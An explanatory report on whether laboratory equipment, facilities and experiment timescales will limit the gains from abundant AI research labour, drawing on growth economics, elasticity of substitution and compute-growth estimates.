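# Laboratory equipment and other physical limits on AI-driven science

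## Why cheap research labour raises a question about equipment

AI-driven science is research in which AI systems do part of the intellectual work, such as reading the literature, proposing hypotheses, planning experiments, writing analysis code and interpreting results. Most sciences also need physical things. A chemist needs a spectrometer and solvents, a biologist needs incubators and living cells, and an astronomer needs telescope time. The supply of AI work depends on chips and software, which have improved very quickly, while the supply of laboratories depends on builders and instrument makers. The pace of many experiments also depends on how fast cells, animals and patients change. If AI work becomes abundant while laboratories stay roughly as they are, it is not obvious how much more science will get done.

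Scientists already use AI in fields with very different physical needs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in its *Data Insights* series that 25% of mathematics preprints (papers that researchers post before journal review) acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Among biology preprints, 17% acknowledged using large language models. A mathematician can often take a proof from first idea to finished paper using only a computer, but a biologist who gets a good hypothesis from a model still has to grow cells to test it.

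### From chips to researcher-equivalents

A researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that does what one human researcher does in the same time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a similar measure, counting AI research effort as the number of human researchers needed to make the same contribution without frontier AI. Estimating that number from the chips in a data centre takes several conversions, and the later ones are much less certain than the earlier ones.

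To compare different makes of chip, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculation by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Calculating speed alone is a poor guide to how quickly a model running on these chips produces tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that a model reads its whole input in parallel, at a rate limited by calculating speed, but writes one token at a time. The hardware must fetch the model's weights from memory again at every step, so memory speed limits the rate of writing. Users served in one batch share each fetch, and with enough of them calculation becomes the limit again. For one large open model running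 on all the Nvidia Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025, the paper estimates an output of 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second. The low end applies to requests with very long inputs, which are typical of agents doing extended work.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents AI chips could run, defining an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, to calculate how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Running nonstop, agents built on the best models would supply as many weekly hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. This comparison counts each agent as roughly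 four workers, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, and it doesn't account for the quality of the work.

Li and Bye's totals count hours and leave quality out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers one way to put it in, writing effective AI labour as

$$C^{\gamma}K$$

where C is the capability of the model, K is the quantity of AI researchers (in practice, the computing power that runs them), and γ says how much a gain in capability is worth relative to a gain in numbers. If γ is 2, doubling capability is worth as much as quadrupling the number of agents. If γ is one half, it is worth only about 1.4 times as many. One route to measuring this, the paper suggests, is to study how much AI speeds up research from end to end. Even a good value of γ would give an average over very uneven tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*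 (2026) models research as a continuum of tasks, some of which AI can perform and some of which only humans can. A system might equal a thousand researchers at analysing scans and none at all at holding a struggling mouse.

The last factor is the share of AI work that goes to research. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calculates that if models matched a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could supply the output of millions of competent engineers working on AI research, a field with probably fewer than 10,000 human researchers at the frontier. But research has to compete for those data centres. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing lies outside the leading laboratories, and that the likely users include smaller developers and systems for images, robotics and recommendations. It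 also found that the number of tokens people use has grown about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a fixed model grows about 3.4-fold. If both trends continue, access to the best models will become more expensive, and university laboratories will have to bid against every other user. AI research labour may therefore stay more expensive for a while than the number of potential agents would lead one to expect.

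### How fast the supply is growing

Juniewicz and You of Epoch AI found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5 times a year. Growth was faster in 2023, at about sixfold, when Nvidia's H100 set off a surge. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

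This figure describes new chips, and the total stock of chips can grow at a different rate. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the total stock had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The number of researcher-equivalents depends on how many agents the stock can run, which has grown faster. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) reports that this number grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The difference comes largely from newer chips, which are far better at running agents than their calculating speed implies. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, replays real coding-agent sessions on a system and measures how many it can sustain at an acceptable speed. On this test Nvidia's GB300 ran 57.5 agents per chip and the older H200 ran 1.4, according to Nvidia figures in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With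 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. A jump of that size happens once per generation of hardware, and Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow.

MacAskill and Moorhouse combine growth in computing with gains in software efficiency and estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, or 75-fold if they also count improvements that developers make to a model after its main training. They assume that research keeps a constant share of AI use and that extra computing is used to run more AI researchers, not to let each one think for longer. The constant share may be too cautious, at least inside AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. The number of human researchers, by contrast, grows by about 4% a year. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because a headcount leaves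 out the better computers and tools that human researchers also get each year.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter (Juniewicz and You) | 2.5× | 30 months |
| Capacity to run a fixed model (Epoch AI) | 3.4× | 23 months |
| Capacity to run agents (Li) | 4.6× | 18 months |
| AI research effort, software gains included (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 25× | 9 months |

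The rates in the table vary widely, but it does not matter much here which row is right, because even the slowest rate implies a tenfold increase in two and a half years.

### What an experiment needs besides thought

A test of whether a new compound slows tumour growth in mice, for example, needs an instrument, in this case a scanner to measure the tumours. It needs space, including a room with controlled air and temperature for the cages. It uses up materials: the compound, reagents, feed and mice. People or robots must dose the animals and clean up after them. The test also takes time, because the tumours need weeks to grow.

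Instruments, laboratory buildings, robots and large shared facilities are durable, and together they make up research capital. The central question in this subject is about physical research inputs, which include both research capital and the reagents, animals and places in clinical trials that experiments use up.

More money speeds up access to some of these inputs much more than others. A laboratory with funds can usually get more reagents, mice, a standard microscope or another technician within months, but a large facility can take more than a decade. The governing council of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first beam went round it in 2008. More money might have brought that date forward by some years, but not to 1995. In biological studies, a larger budget pays for more mice and patients but doesn't make them age faster.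 A laboratory mouse lives two or three years, so a study of its whole lifespan takes that long, and a trial that measures survival after five years takes at least five years.

Whether equipment takes months or years to obtain also depends on total demand. One laboratory can buy a microscope quickly, but if every laboratory in the world wants ten more, the makers need new factories, more lens grinders and more service engineers. AI hardware has faced the same limits. Li and Bye start their count from memory chips because memory limits production, and they warn that slow data-centre construction could delay the use of the hardware. AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the build-out, and factories and construction still limit its pace. Even so, that pace is 2.5-fold a year, which is unusually fast for heavy physical goods. The case shows that physical inputs lag behind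 demand, but that enough money can make the lag short. It is less clear whether anyone would spend that much on centrifuges and animal houses.

### One microscope, ten scientists, then a hundred

Suppose ten scientists share a microscope with 2,000 usable hours a year. Each experiment takes 20 hours on it, so the microscope can handle 100 experiments a year. Each scientist can plan and analyse at most ten a year, so both the scientists and the microscope are fully used. If ninety more scientists join, each scientist's share of microscope time falls from 200 hours a year to 20. If the new scientists only plan more experiments of the same sort, the laboratory still completes 100 a year.

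The newcomers could instead drop the experiments least likely to teach anything, cut each session from 20 hours to 10, or find new results in old images. To the extent that this works, scientists replace microscope hours. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution. If a laboratory produces a fixed quantity of results as cheaply as it can, and scientists become 1% more expensive relative to microscope hours, the elasticity is the percentage by which the laboratory raises its ratio of microscope hours to scientists. At an elasticity of zero, the laboratory cannot change the ratio at all, as when the ninety newcomers merely queue. In this report, inputs are complements if their elasticity is below one and substitutes if it is above one.

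The dividing line is an elasticity of one because, below it, output approaches a ceiling when only one input grows without limit. The figures below use the standard constant-elasticity formula, with a starting output of 100 and equal weight on the scientists and the microscope.

| Elasticity of substitution | Results with 100 scientists, one microscope | Results with unlimited scientists, one microscope |
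|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 182 | 200 |
| 1 | 316 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 433 | no ceiling |

When scientists and equipment are complements, meaning the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, the microscope limits the laboratory's output however many scientists join. At an elasticity of 0.5, the first ninety newcomers bring output most of the way to that limit. At an elasticity of one or above, output grows without limit as scientists are added, although each adds less than the one before.

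This number is hard to estimate, as early work on AI research shows. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity between research labour and AI's main equipment, the computing power used to run trial versions of models. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, but when they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity was near zero. Their explanation also applies to other sciences. More thinking can largely make up for scarce equipment if small experiments are a good guide to large ones, but not if only the large ones are informative.

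*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how much an AI researcher gets from a given amount of experimental computing when it thinks more about each experiment. One version, which often wrote down numerical predictions beforehand and listed conditions for abandoning a run, was 1.38 times as efficient with experimental computing as the same model at its ordinary maximum effort, at 53% more total cost. The uncertainty range, 0.86 to 2.18, includes the possibility of no gain, so the result only hints that more thinking can substitute for experimental computing.

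The shared microscope also illustrates the difference between throughput, the number of experiments the laboratory finishes in a given time, and latency, the time one experiment takes from start to result. If the cells must grow for three weeks before imaging, nine more microscopes, with enough incubators to match, would raise throughput from 100 experiments a year to 1,000, but each experiment would still take more than three weeks. This delay matters little when the scientists can run their experiments in parallel, but when each experiment depends on the result of the one before, a series of ten takes at least thirty weeks, however many microscopes the laboratory owns. More thinking can shorten the series only if it lets the scientists skip an experiment or try several possible next steps at once.

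### The question and three answers to it

Cheap research labour raises the question of whether physical research inputs must grow in step with researcher-equivalents, and how much output is lost if they do not. In the microscope example, ten scientists with one microscope produce 100, and we assume that a hundred scientists with ten microscopes would produce 1,000. With only one microscope, the hundred scientists produce 182 if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, a loss of more than four-fifths. At an elasticity of 2 they produce 433, still a loss of more than half. Equipment therefore matters even when researchers can easily substitute for it. The ease of substitution determines whether output keeps rising as researchers are added without new equipment or levels off, and how much a laboratory should be willing to pay for another microscope.

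One answer is that equipment will limit the gains, because thinking and experiments are complements, so once thinking is plentiful, the pace of science depends on instruments, facilities and waiting times. A more hopeful answer is that better thinking reduces the number of experiments needed, because abundant AI work can choose them well, learn more from each and predict the results of many others without running them. The third answer is that science does need the equipment, but laboratories will grow as fast as needed, because plentiful ideas make each instrument more valuable, and AI and robots can help build and run new ones.

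## How growth models treat laboratory equipment

Economists who study long-run growth describe research with an idea production function, a formula for how much new knowledge a given set of research inputs produces. Equipment can hold science back in these models only if the formula includes it, and often it does not. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) observe that most research-based growth models count researchers' labour as the only input to research, while some use total research spending instead. Both choices go back to papers Paul Romer wrote around 1990, one alone and one with Luis Rivera-Batiz.

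### Ideas from researchers alone

In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) treats knowledge as a stock of designs for new machines. Researchers add to the stock at the rate

$$\dot{A} = \delta H_A A$$

Here A is the number of existing designs and Ȧ is the number of new ones per year. H_A is the human capital employed in research, meaning the researchers' education and training, and the constant δ is the productivity of research. A appears on the right because researchers learn from old designs. An engineer today may have the same schooling as an engineer a century ago but can draw on a hundred more years of solved problems. All researchers can use all of A at the same time, since one person reading a patent doesn't stop anyone else from reading it.

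In Romer's model, manufacturing uses equipment but research does not. Research also uses no manual labour, which Romer defines as skills such as eye-hand coordination, so the model leaves out the technician who doses the mice. Romer calls this an "extreme specification" and adopts it because it allows an algebraic solution. He presumes that a milder version, in which research relies more on human capital and knowledge than manufacturing does, would have the same basic dynamics. That seems fair for the economy in his paper, where the total supply of human capital is constant, but it is a much less safe assumption when research labour multiplies and other inputs do not.

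With δ and A fixed, a hundredfold rise in H_A raises the flow of new designs a hundredfold, because Romer assumed, again mainly for convenience, that output is proportional to H_A. This assumption rules out queues for instruments and the more ordinary waste of many researchers pursuing the same idea.

### Research with the inputs of a factory

Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1990), in *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, set this formula, which they call knowledge-driven, beside an opposite one. In their lab-equipment specification, research uses the same inputs as manufacturing in the same proportions:

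$$\dot{A} = B H^{\alpha} L^{\beta} \int_0^A x(i)^{1-\alpha-\beta}\, di$$

H is the human capital and L the unskilled labour used in research, and x(i) is the quantity of machines of type i that laboratories use. The paper's examples are personal computers and oscilloscopes. The integral adds up the contributions of all the machine types invented so far. B is a scaling constant, and α and β measure how strongly the output of new designs responds to H and L, so 1% more human capital yields about α% more designs. In this version, old knowledge helps researchers only through the machines built from it, as when a biologist uses a DNA sequencer without knowing how it was designed.

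The model treats all machine types alike, so laboratories spread their capital evenly over them. Each x(i) then equals K/A, where K is the total stock of research capital, and the formula reduces to

$$\dot{A} = B H^{\alpha} L^{\beta} K^{1-\alpha-\beta} A^{\alpha+\beta}$$

Economists call a product of powers like this a Cobb-Douglas function. If the exponent on equipment is 0.3, close to capital's share of income in many economies, the exponents on the two kinds of labour add up to 0.7. A hundredfold rise in both kinds of labour, with K and A unchanged, then raises the flow of designs by a factor of 100 to the power 0.7, or about 25, which is a quarter of what the knowledge-driven formula would give. If AI increases only the thinking, and α is 0.5, the flow rises only tenfold, because the amount of hands-on labour hasn't changed.

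Rivera-Batiz and Romer asked what two identical, isolated countries gain by opening the border between them. With the knowledge-driven formula, long-run growth speeds up only when ideas cross the border as well as machines. With the lab-equipment formula, trade in machines alone produces the whole increase, and exchanging ideas adds nothing. The two cases differ only in the formula for research; the factories and consumers are the same. Rivera-Batiz and Romer regard neither formula as a complete description.

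Acemoglu (2016), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, a lecture course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, teaches a simpler lab-equipment model:

$$\dot{N} = \eta Z$$

N is the number of machine types, the same as A above. Z is the quantity of goods that the economy uses for research each year, and η is the number of new designs that each unit of goods yields. Groth (2014) writes in *The Lab-Equipment Model* that an invention takes on average a certain flow of goods "and nothing else". The formula is a useful benchmark for economists because it minimises the side benefits that one firm's research has for other firms. It is awkward for studying cheap research labour because researchers no longer appear as a separate input that one could multiply by a hundred. Cheaper research labour could enter only as a rise in η, and the formula gives no way to work out how large that rise would be.

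### When equipment is harder to replace

The Cobb-Douglas form fixes the elasticity of substitution at one. Growiec and colleagues object to this because it allows extra people to make up for missing equipment however scarce the equipment becomes. The constant-elasticity formula, which gave the figures for the shared microscope, leaves the number open:

$$Q = \left[ s K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-s) R^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} \right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

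Q is the flow of new ideas, K is equipment and R is research labour. Each is measured as a multiple of its starting level, so all three begin at one. The elasticity of substitution between equipment and labour is σ, and s is equipment's share of the research budget at the start, if laboratories have chosen the cheapest mix of the two for their output. As σ approaches one, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function with exponents s and 1−s. The formula omits existing knowledge because it is held constant here.

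The arithmetic is easiest at an elasticity of 0.5, where with a 30% equipment share the formula simplifies to

$$Q = \frac{1}{0.3/K + 0.7/R}$$

The same sum applies to a ten-day project with three days at the instrument and seven days of thinking that do not overlap. If thinking becomes a hundred times as fast, the seven days shrink to under two hours. The project then takes 3.07 days, so the laboratory completes about 3.3 times as many projects in a year. Reducing the thinking time to zero would save less than two more hours per project.

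The table gives the flow of ideas as a multiple of its starting level, with a 30% equipment share and no new equipment.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research labour ×100 | Research labour ×1,000 | Unlimited research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 126 | no ceiling |
| 0.75 | 10.9 | 19.7 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With an elasticity below one, the ceiling on output may be far away. At 0.75, the middle of the 0.7 to 0.8 range that Growiec and colleagues estimate for the United States, a thousandfold increase in research labour brings output only about halfway to the limit. At 0.5, a hundredfold increase achieves nearly all the possible gain. Models that divide research into many essential tasks, such as the one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, apply the same kind of formula to tasks instead of inputs.

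To find the ceiling for any elasticity below one, let R grow without limit. The labour term vanishes and leaves

$$Q_{\max} = \left(\frac{1}{s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

with equipment at its starting level. At an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is one, so the ceiling is simply one divided by the equipment share. At 0.75 the exponent is three, and the ceiling is the cube of that number. Small differences in the share therefore have large effects.

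| Equipment share at the start | Elasticity 0.75: labour ×100 | Elasticity 0.75: ceiling | Elasticity 0.5: labour ×100 | Elasticity 0.5: ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39 | 1,000 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 10.9 | 37 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Two people who agree on the elasticity may still expect very different limits if one is thinking of a field that spends a tenth of its budget on equipment and the other of a field that spends half. Different combinations of elasticity and equipment share can also give similar increases in output. A hundredfold increase in labour gives about 9 times the output at an elasticity of 0.5 and a 10% share, and 10.9 times at an elasticity of 0.75 and a 30% share. Researchers could not tell from a single observed increase in output which combination was right, although the two imply ceilings of 10 and 37 times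 the original output.

A surge in research labour can also change how much additional equipment raises output. If equipment starts with a 30% share, 1% more of it initially raises output by about 0.3%. After labour has risen a hundredfold, that 1% still adds about 0.3% if the elasticity is one, but about 0.67% if it is 0.75 and 0.98% if it is 0.5. In the last case, nearly all further progress has to come from equipment, so a laboratory free to choose would spend its next dollar on it.

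### Buying equipment out of growing output

The figures so far hold equipment fixed, but cheaper research labour frees money to buy more of it. Suppose a laboratory spends $30 of every $100 on equipment and $70 on researchers, and AI then cuts the cost of research labour to a hundredth. The same work now costs $30.70. If the laboratory's budget and equipment prices stay the same, it can do about 3.3 times as much research, even if it cannot substitute labour for equipment at all.

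| Elasticity of substitution | Labour ×100, equipment fixed | Labour at 1/100 of the cost, same total budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 10.9 | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.3 |

Being able to move money between researchers and equipment helps most when it is hardest to substitute one for the other. At an elasticity of 0.5, the laboratory would raise equipment's share of the budget from 30% to 81% and produce more than twice as much as it would with fixed equipment. At an elasticity of one, it would not shift any money, because the best share to spend on equipment stays at 30% whatever researchers cost.

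Getting the full hundredfold increase takes a hundred times the equipment. If a country spends 3% of its output on research and 30% of that on equipment, it spends 0.9% of its output on equipment. Buying a hundred times as much at today's prices would take 90% of everything the country produces. Most of the increase in equipment would therefore require a much larger economy or much cheaper instruments.

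Lab-equipment models build in growth of this kind, because new designs make the whole economy more productive. In Acemoglu's version, output is

$$Y = \frac{N L}{1-\beta}$$

where L is now the total number of workers and β is the exponent on labour in the production of goods. If the economy spends a fraction z of its output on research, the number of designs grows at the rate

$$\frac{\dot{N}}{N} = \frac{\eta z L}{1-\beta}$$

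Every term on the right-hand side is constant, so growth is steady. Twice as many designs mean twice as much output, which pays for twice as much research. The model of Rivera-Batiz and Romer works similarly. In the reduced formula, the exponents on K and A are 0.3 and 0.7, which sum to one, so doubling both doubles the flow of new designs without adding people. In an economy like this, a shortage of equipment after a one-time jump in research labour is temporary, because research adds to output and part of that output becomes equipment until the stock catches up.

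Even a temporary shortage of equipment may last a long time. Growiec and colleagues assume that research capital loses 15% of its value a year, a rate they describe as something of a consensus. At that rate, if a country raised its yearly purchases a hundredfold overnight and kept them there, its stock of research capital would reach 16 times its old size after one year, 56 times after five and 80 times after ten. Growth would be slower if the country had to wait for factories or builders. By their estimate, the stock of research capital in the United States grew 3.4% a year between 1968 and 2019, and at that pace a hundredfold increase would take more than 130 years. It would take five years if the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of new AI chips has recently.

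Acemoglu's lab-equipment model does not show how long a shortage would last, because it has no construction delays. Machines wear out completely in use, firms replace them at once from current output, and the economy moves straight to its long-run growth rate. Rivera-Batiz and Romer instead model capital as a stock that people build up through saving, which is closer to how laboratories come about, but they too concentrate on steady growth and do not analyse the path towards it.

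Research labour may also keep growing faster than equipment. If labour grows 2.5-fold a year and equipment 10% a year, from the same starting point and with the same 30% share for equipment, the results depend on the elasticity. At an elasticity of one, the flow of ideas grows about 95% every year, since its growth is a weighted average of the two. At an elasticity of 0.5, it grows 81% in the first year and 54%, 33%, 21% and 15% in the next four. Its growth rate then keeps falling towards 10%, the growth rate of equipment. Whenever the elasticity is below one, the input that grows more slowly sets the long-run pace, so rapid early growth would be a poor guide to later growth.

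Equipment then limits growth permanently unless its own growth speeds up, which depends on who or what makes it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of automation and finds that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, dramatically raises growth on its own. Automating research would accelerate this change but may not cause it alone. *R&D Capital* (Growiec, 2022) shows that research and the accumulation of research capital can together sustain steady growth, even with diminishing returns and a constant population. These results make automating instrument factories and building sites about as important to AI-driven science as automating thought.

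Some physical inputs cannot be reproduced at any price. Acemoglu finds that when research depends on a scarce factor, scientists in his example, growth cannot last unless earlier ideas keep making that factor more productive. The same logic applies to a scarce physical input. The number of high, dry mountain tops with dark skies is limited, but better detectors can make a telescope on any of them more productive. Growiec and colleagues point to how much telescopes have improved from Galileo's to the Very Large Telescope in Chile. In the constant-elasticity formula, an instrument that does the work of two counts as two, so a discovery that doubles the usefulness of every instrument also doubles the ceiling. The long-run limit therefore comes from inputs that people can neither multiply nor improve quickly.

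### Effective researchers

Equipment also enters the evidence on research productivity, though this is easy to miss. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom and colleagues (2020) treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. This formula looks like Romer's, with people as the only input. They find that the effective number of researchers has risen substantially while their productivity has fallen sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which takes more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as it did in the early 1970s.

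An effective researcher, however, is a unit of spending. Bloom and colleagues take total spending on research and divide it by the wage of a scientist:

$$\text{effective researchers} = \frac{\text{research spending}}{\text{scientist's wage}}$$

If research effort is measured as the number of scientists the whole budget could hire, money spent on microscopes, reagents and buildings counts as additional researchers.

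Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, which shares its title with the paper by Bloom and colleagues, gives an example. Between 1950 and 2000, an industry's annual research spending rises from $20 million to $80 million and a scientist's salary rises from $20,000 to $80,000, both adjusted for inflation. By the measure of Bloom and colleagues, the industry has 1,000 effective researchers in each year, so its research effort has not changed. But if half the budget goes on salaries, the industry employs 500 actual scientists in each year, and the other half of the budget grows from $10 million to $40 million. Each scientist in 2000 therefore has four times as much to spend on equipment and materials.

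The measure thus allows for equipment that improves in step with wages, and treats that as normal in a growing economy. Bloom and colleagues report that research productivity has fallen despite such improvement, so omitting equipment cannot explain the fall. Growiec and colleagues dispute the conclusion. They count research capital separately and argue that equipment has become scarce and ideas have not become harder to find. Part of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measure results. Growiec and colleagues mainly use the number of patent applications, which has risen faster than the number of effective researchers even before any separate allowance for capital, whereas Bloom and colleagues use proportional improvements in technology and productivity.

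The choice of formula makes little difference to the measured growth of inputs over the past half century. In Growiec and colleagues' figures for the United States, research labour grew 2.1% a year from 1968 to 2019, effective researchers 2.45%, and research capital 3.4%. A Cobb-Douglas combination of labour and capital with a 30% capital share would have grown about 2.5% a year, almost exactly as fast as the number of effective researchers. Because all the inputs grew at similar rates, this period is only a weak test of what happens when one grows much faster than the others.

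Cheap AI labour would break the link between wages and equipment on which the measure relies. Suppose again that research labour grows a hundredfold while its cost per unit falls to a hundredth, with equipment unchanged. Total spending stays the same. Dividing that spending by a human scientist's wage gives the same number of effective researchers as before, although there is a hundred times as much research labour. Dividing it by the new price of research labour gives a hundred times as many, as if the equipment had multiplied too. The actual gain would lie between the two, at about 25-fold with an elasticity of one and 3.3-fold with an elasticity of 0.5, and calculating it would require counting the equipment separately.

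## The view that equipment will cap the gains

The argument that equipment will cap the gains has four premises. First, research consists of many essential tasks. Second, doing one task very well does little to make up for doing another badly. Third, some of the tasks are physical, so an AI system that only thinks cannot do them. Fourth, the instruments and experiments behind the physical tasks improve too slowly to keep up with abundant AI reasoning. Economists have worked out the mathematics of essential tasks in detail, but there is less evidence that laboratory equipment is the essential input that will run short.

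### Essential tasks

In 1967 the economist William Baumol pointed out that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up a growing share. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model of research, people and machines divide up the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. If machines take over some tasks and then become more and more plentiful, the flow of new ideas rises towards a limit set by the researchers who do the rest.

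The earlier example of a ten-day project, with three days at the instrument and seven of thinking, has the same kind of limit. Once thinking is a hundred times as fast, the instrument's share of the time rises from 30% to 98%, and speeding up thinking further saves almost nothing. At an elasticity of one, however, there is no limit. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, multiplies together productivity at four stages of research, from generating questions to testing, and warns that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the whole. But because the stages are multiplied, a tenfold gain in generating questions raises overall productivity tenfold, even if testing never improves. Slow testing lowers output in this formula but doesn't cap it. Two people can therefore agree that research has bottlenecks and still disagree about whether there is a ceiling.

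### People or equipment as the weak link

Two of the three economists who wrote about Baumol and AI, both named Jones, have each since taken the argument further. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back the rest. They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a third of the economy. Total output would rise by only 18% with an elasticity of 0.3, the value they prefer, by 50% with 0.5, and more than threefold with 0.75. If machines eventually did 95% of tasks infinitely well but could never do the other 5%, output would rise about 3.6-fold at their preferred elasticity, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

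Jones and Tonetti also estimate that American private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023 if machines had taken on no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at their existing ones. So most of the benefit came from giving machines new tasks rather than making them better at old ones. The exact figure is uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti measured how fast machines took over tasks by asking ChatGPT, and with an elasticity of 0.1 the loss falls to 57%.

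In their simulation, research is paid for out of general output, as in lab-equipment models, so it has the same weak links as the rest of the economy. If automation continues as it has in American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% a year by 2030, and income becomes mathematically infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

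People are the weak links in all these calculations. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Anyone who expects equipment to cap the gains from AI has to show that some machines improve slowly enough to be weak links instead.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, goes part of the way. Research machines in this model include AI, but also microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators, and Jones counts buildings among the costs. Salaries make up about two thirds of research spending, and everything else the remaining third. A laboratory has a fixed budget and spends it wherever it does the most good. With an elasticity of 0.5, if some tasks become infinitely productive and so cost nothing, the greatest possible gain in progress per dollar is

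$$\left(\frac{1}{u}\right)^2$$

where u is the share of the original spending that went on tasks AI has not improved.

| What becomes infinitely productive | Share of spending not improved | Greatest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Half of non-labour inputs | 5/6 | 1.44× |
| All non-labour inputs | 2/3 | 2.25× |
| 90% of human tasks, no equipment | 2/5 | 6.25× |
| All human tasks, no equipment | 1/3 | 9× |
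| 90% of human tasks and all non-labour inputs | 1/15 | 225× |

Jones gives the figures of 1.44, 2.25 and 225. The two rows without better equipment use the same formula but assume that AI takes over human work and leaves the instruments unchanged. With 90% of human tasks automated, the possible gain is 225-fold if telescopes and reactors also become infinitely productive, and about sixfold if they don't. Even the ninefold limit assumes that the laboratory can use its savings on salaries to buy more equipment at today's prices. With a fixed stock of equipment, the limit would be threefold.

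Jones offers two reasons to think the elasticity is about 0.5. The first is earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on research teams, which found values below one in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, with a median of about 0.5. But that work compared teams made up of different people, so it measured how far a strong colleague makes up for a weak one. That may have little to do with how far thinking can make up for missing equipment.

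The other reason is that past tools have greatly improved parts of research without speeding up whole fields by nearly as much. Inverting one of the large matrices used in modern economics would take Jones a lifetime by hand and takes a computer a minute, yet economists have not come to understand the economy millions of times faster. Telescopes and spectrometers outdo human senses by similarly huge factors. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, has by itself done little to speed up drug design as a whole.

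This is good evidence that research tasks are complements, but it is weaker evidence that equipment will be the limit, and may even be evidence against that view. If instruments improved enormously and science did not speed up to match, something else was scarce, and the obvious candidate is human thought. Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. An AI system that made those decisions well would relieve the shortage that held back the gains from earlier machines.

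### The physical part of research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett assessed 14 tasks of medical scientists from the occupational survey O*NET. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of the tasks, and for only one of the five most important. Much of the rest is physical work, such as preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. But they also left planning and directing studies out of the six, though this depends more on judgement over a long project than on manual work. AI agents could do much of it without a laboratory, so the count overstates how much of the job needs one.

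A share of tasks is also different from a share of time. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that says speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part took. If reading and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them a hundred times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. However, the slow parts Blekhman describes include peer review, which more laboratory equipment would not speed up.

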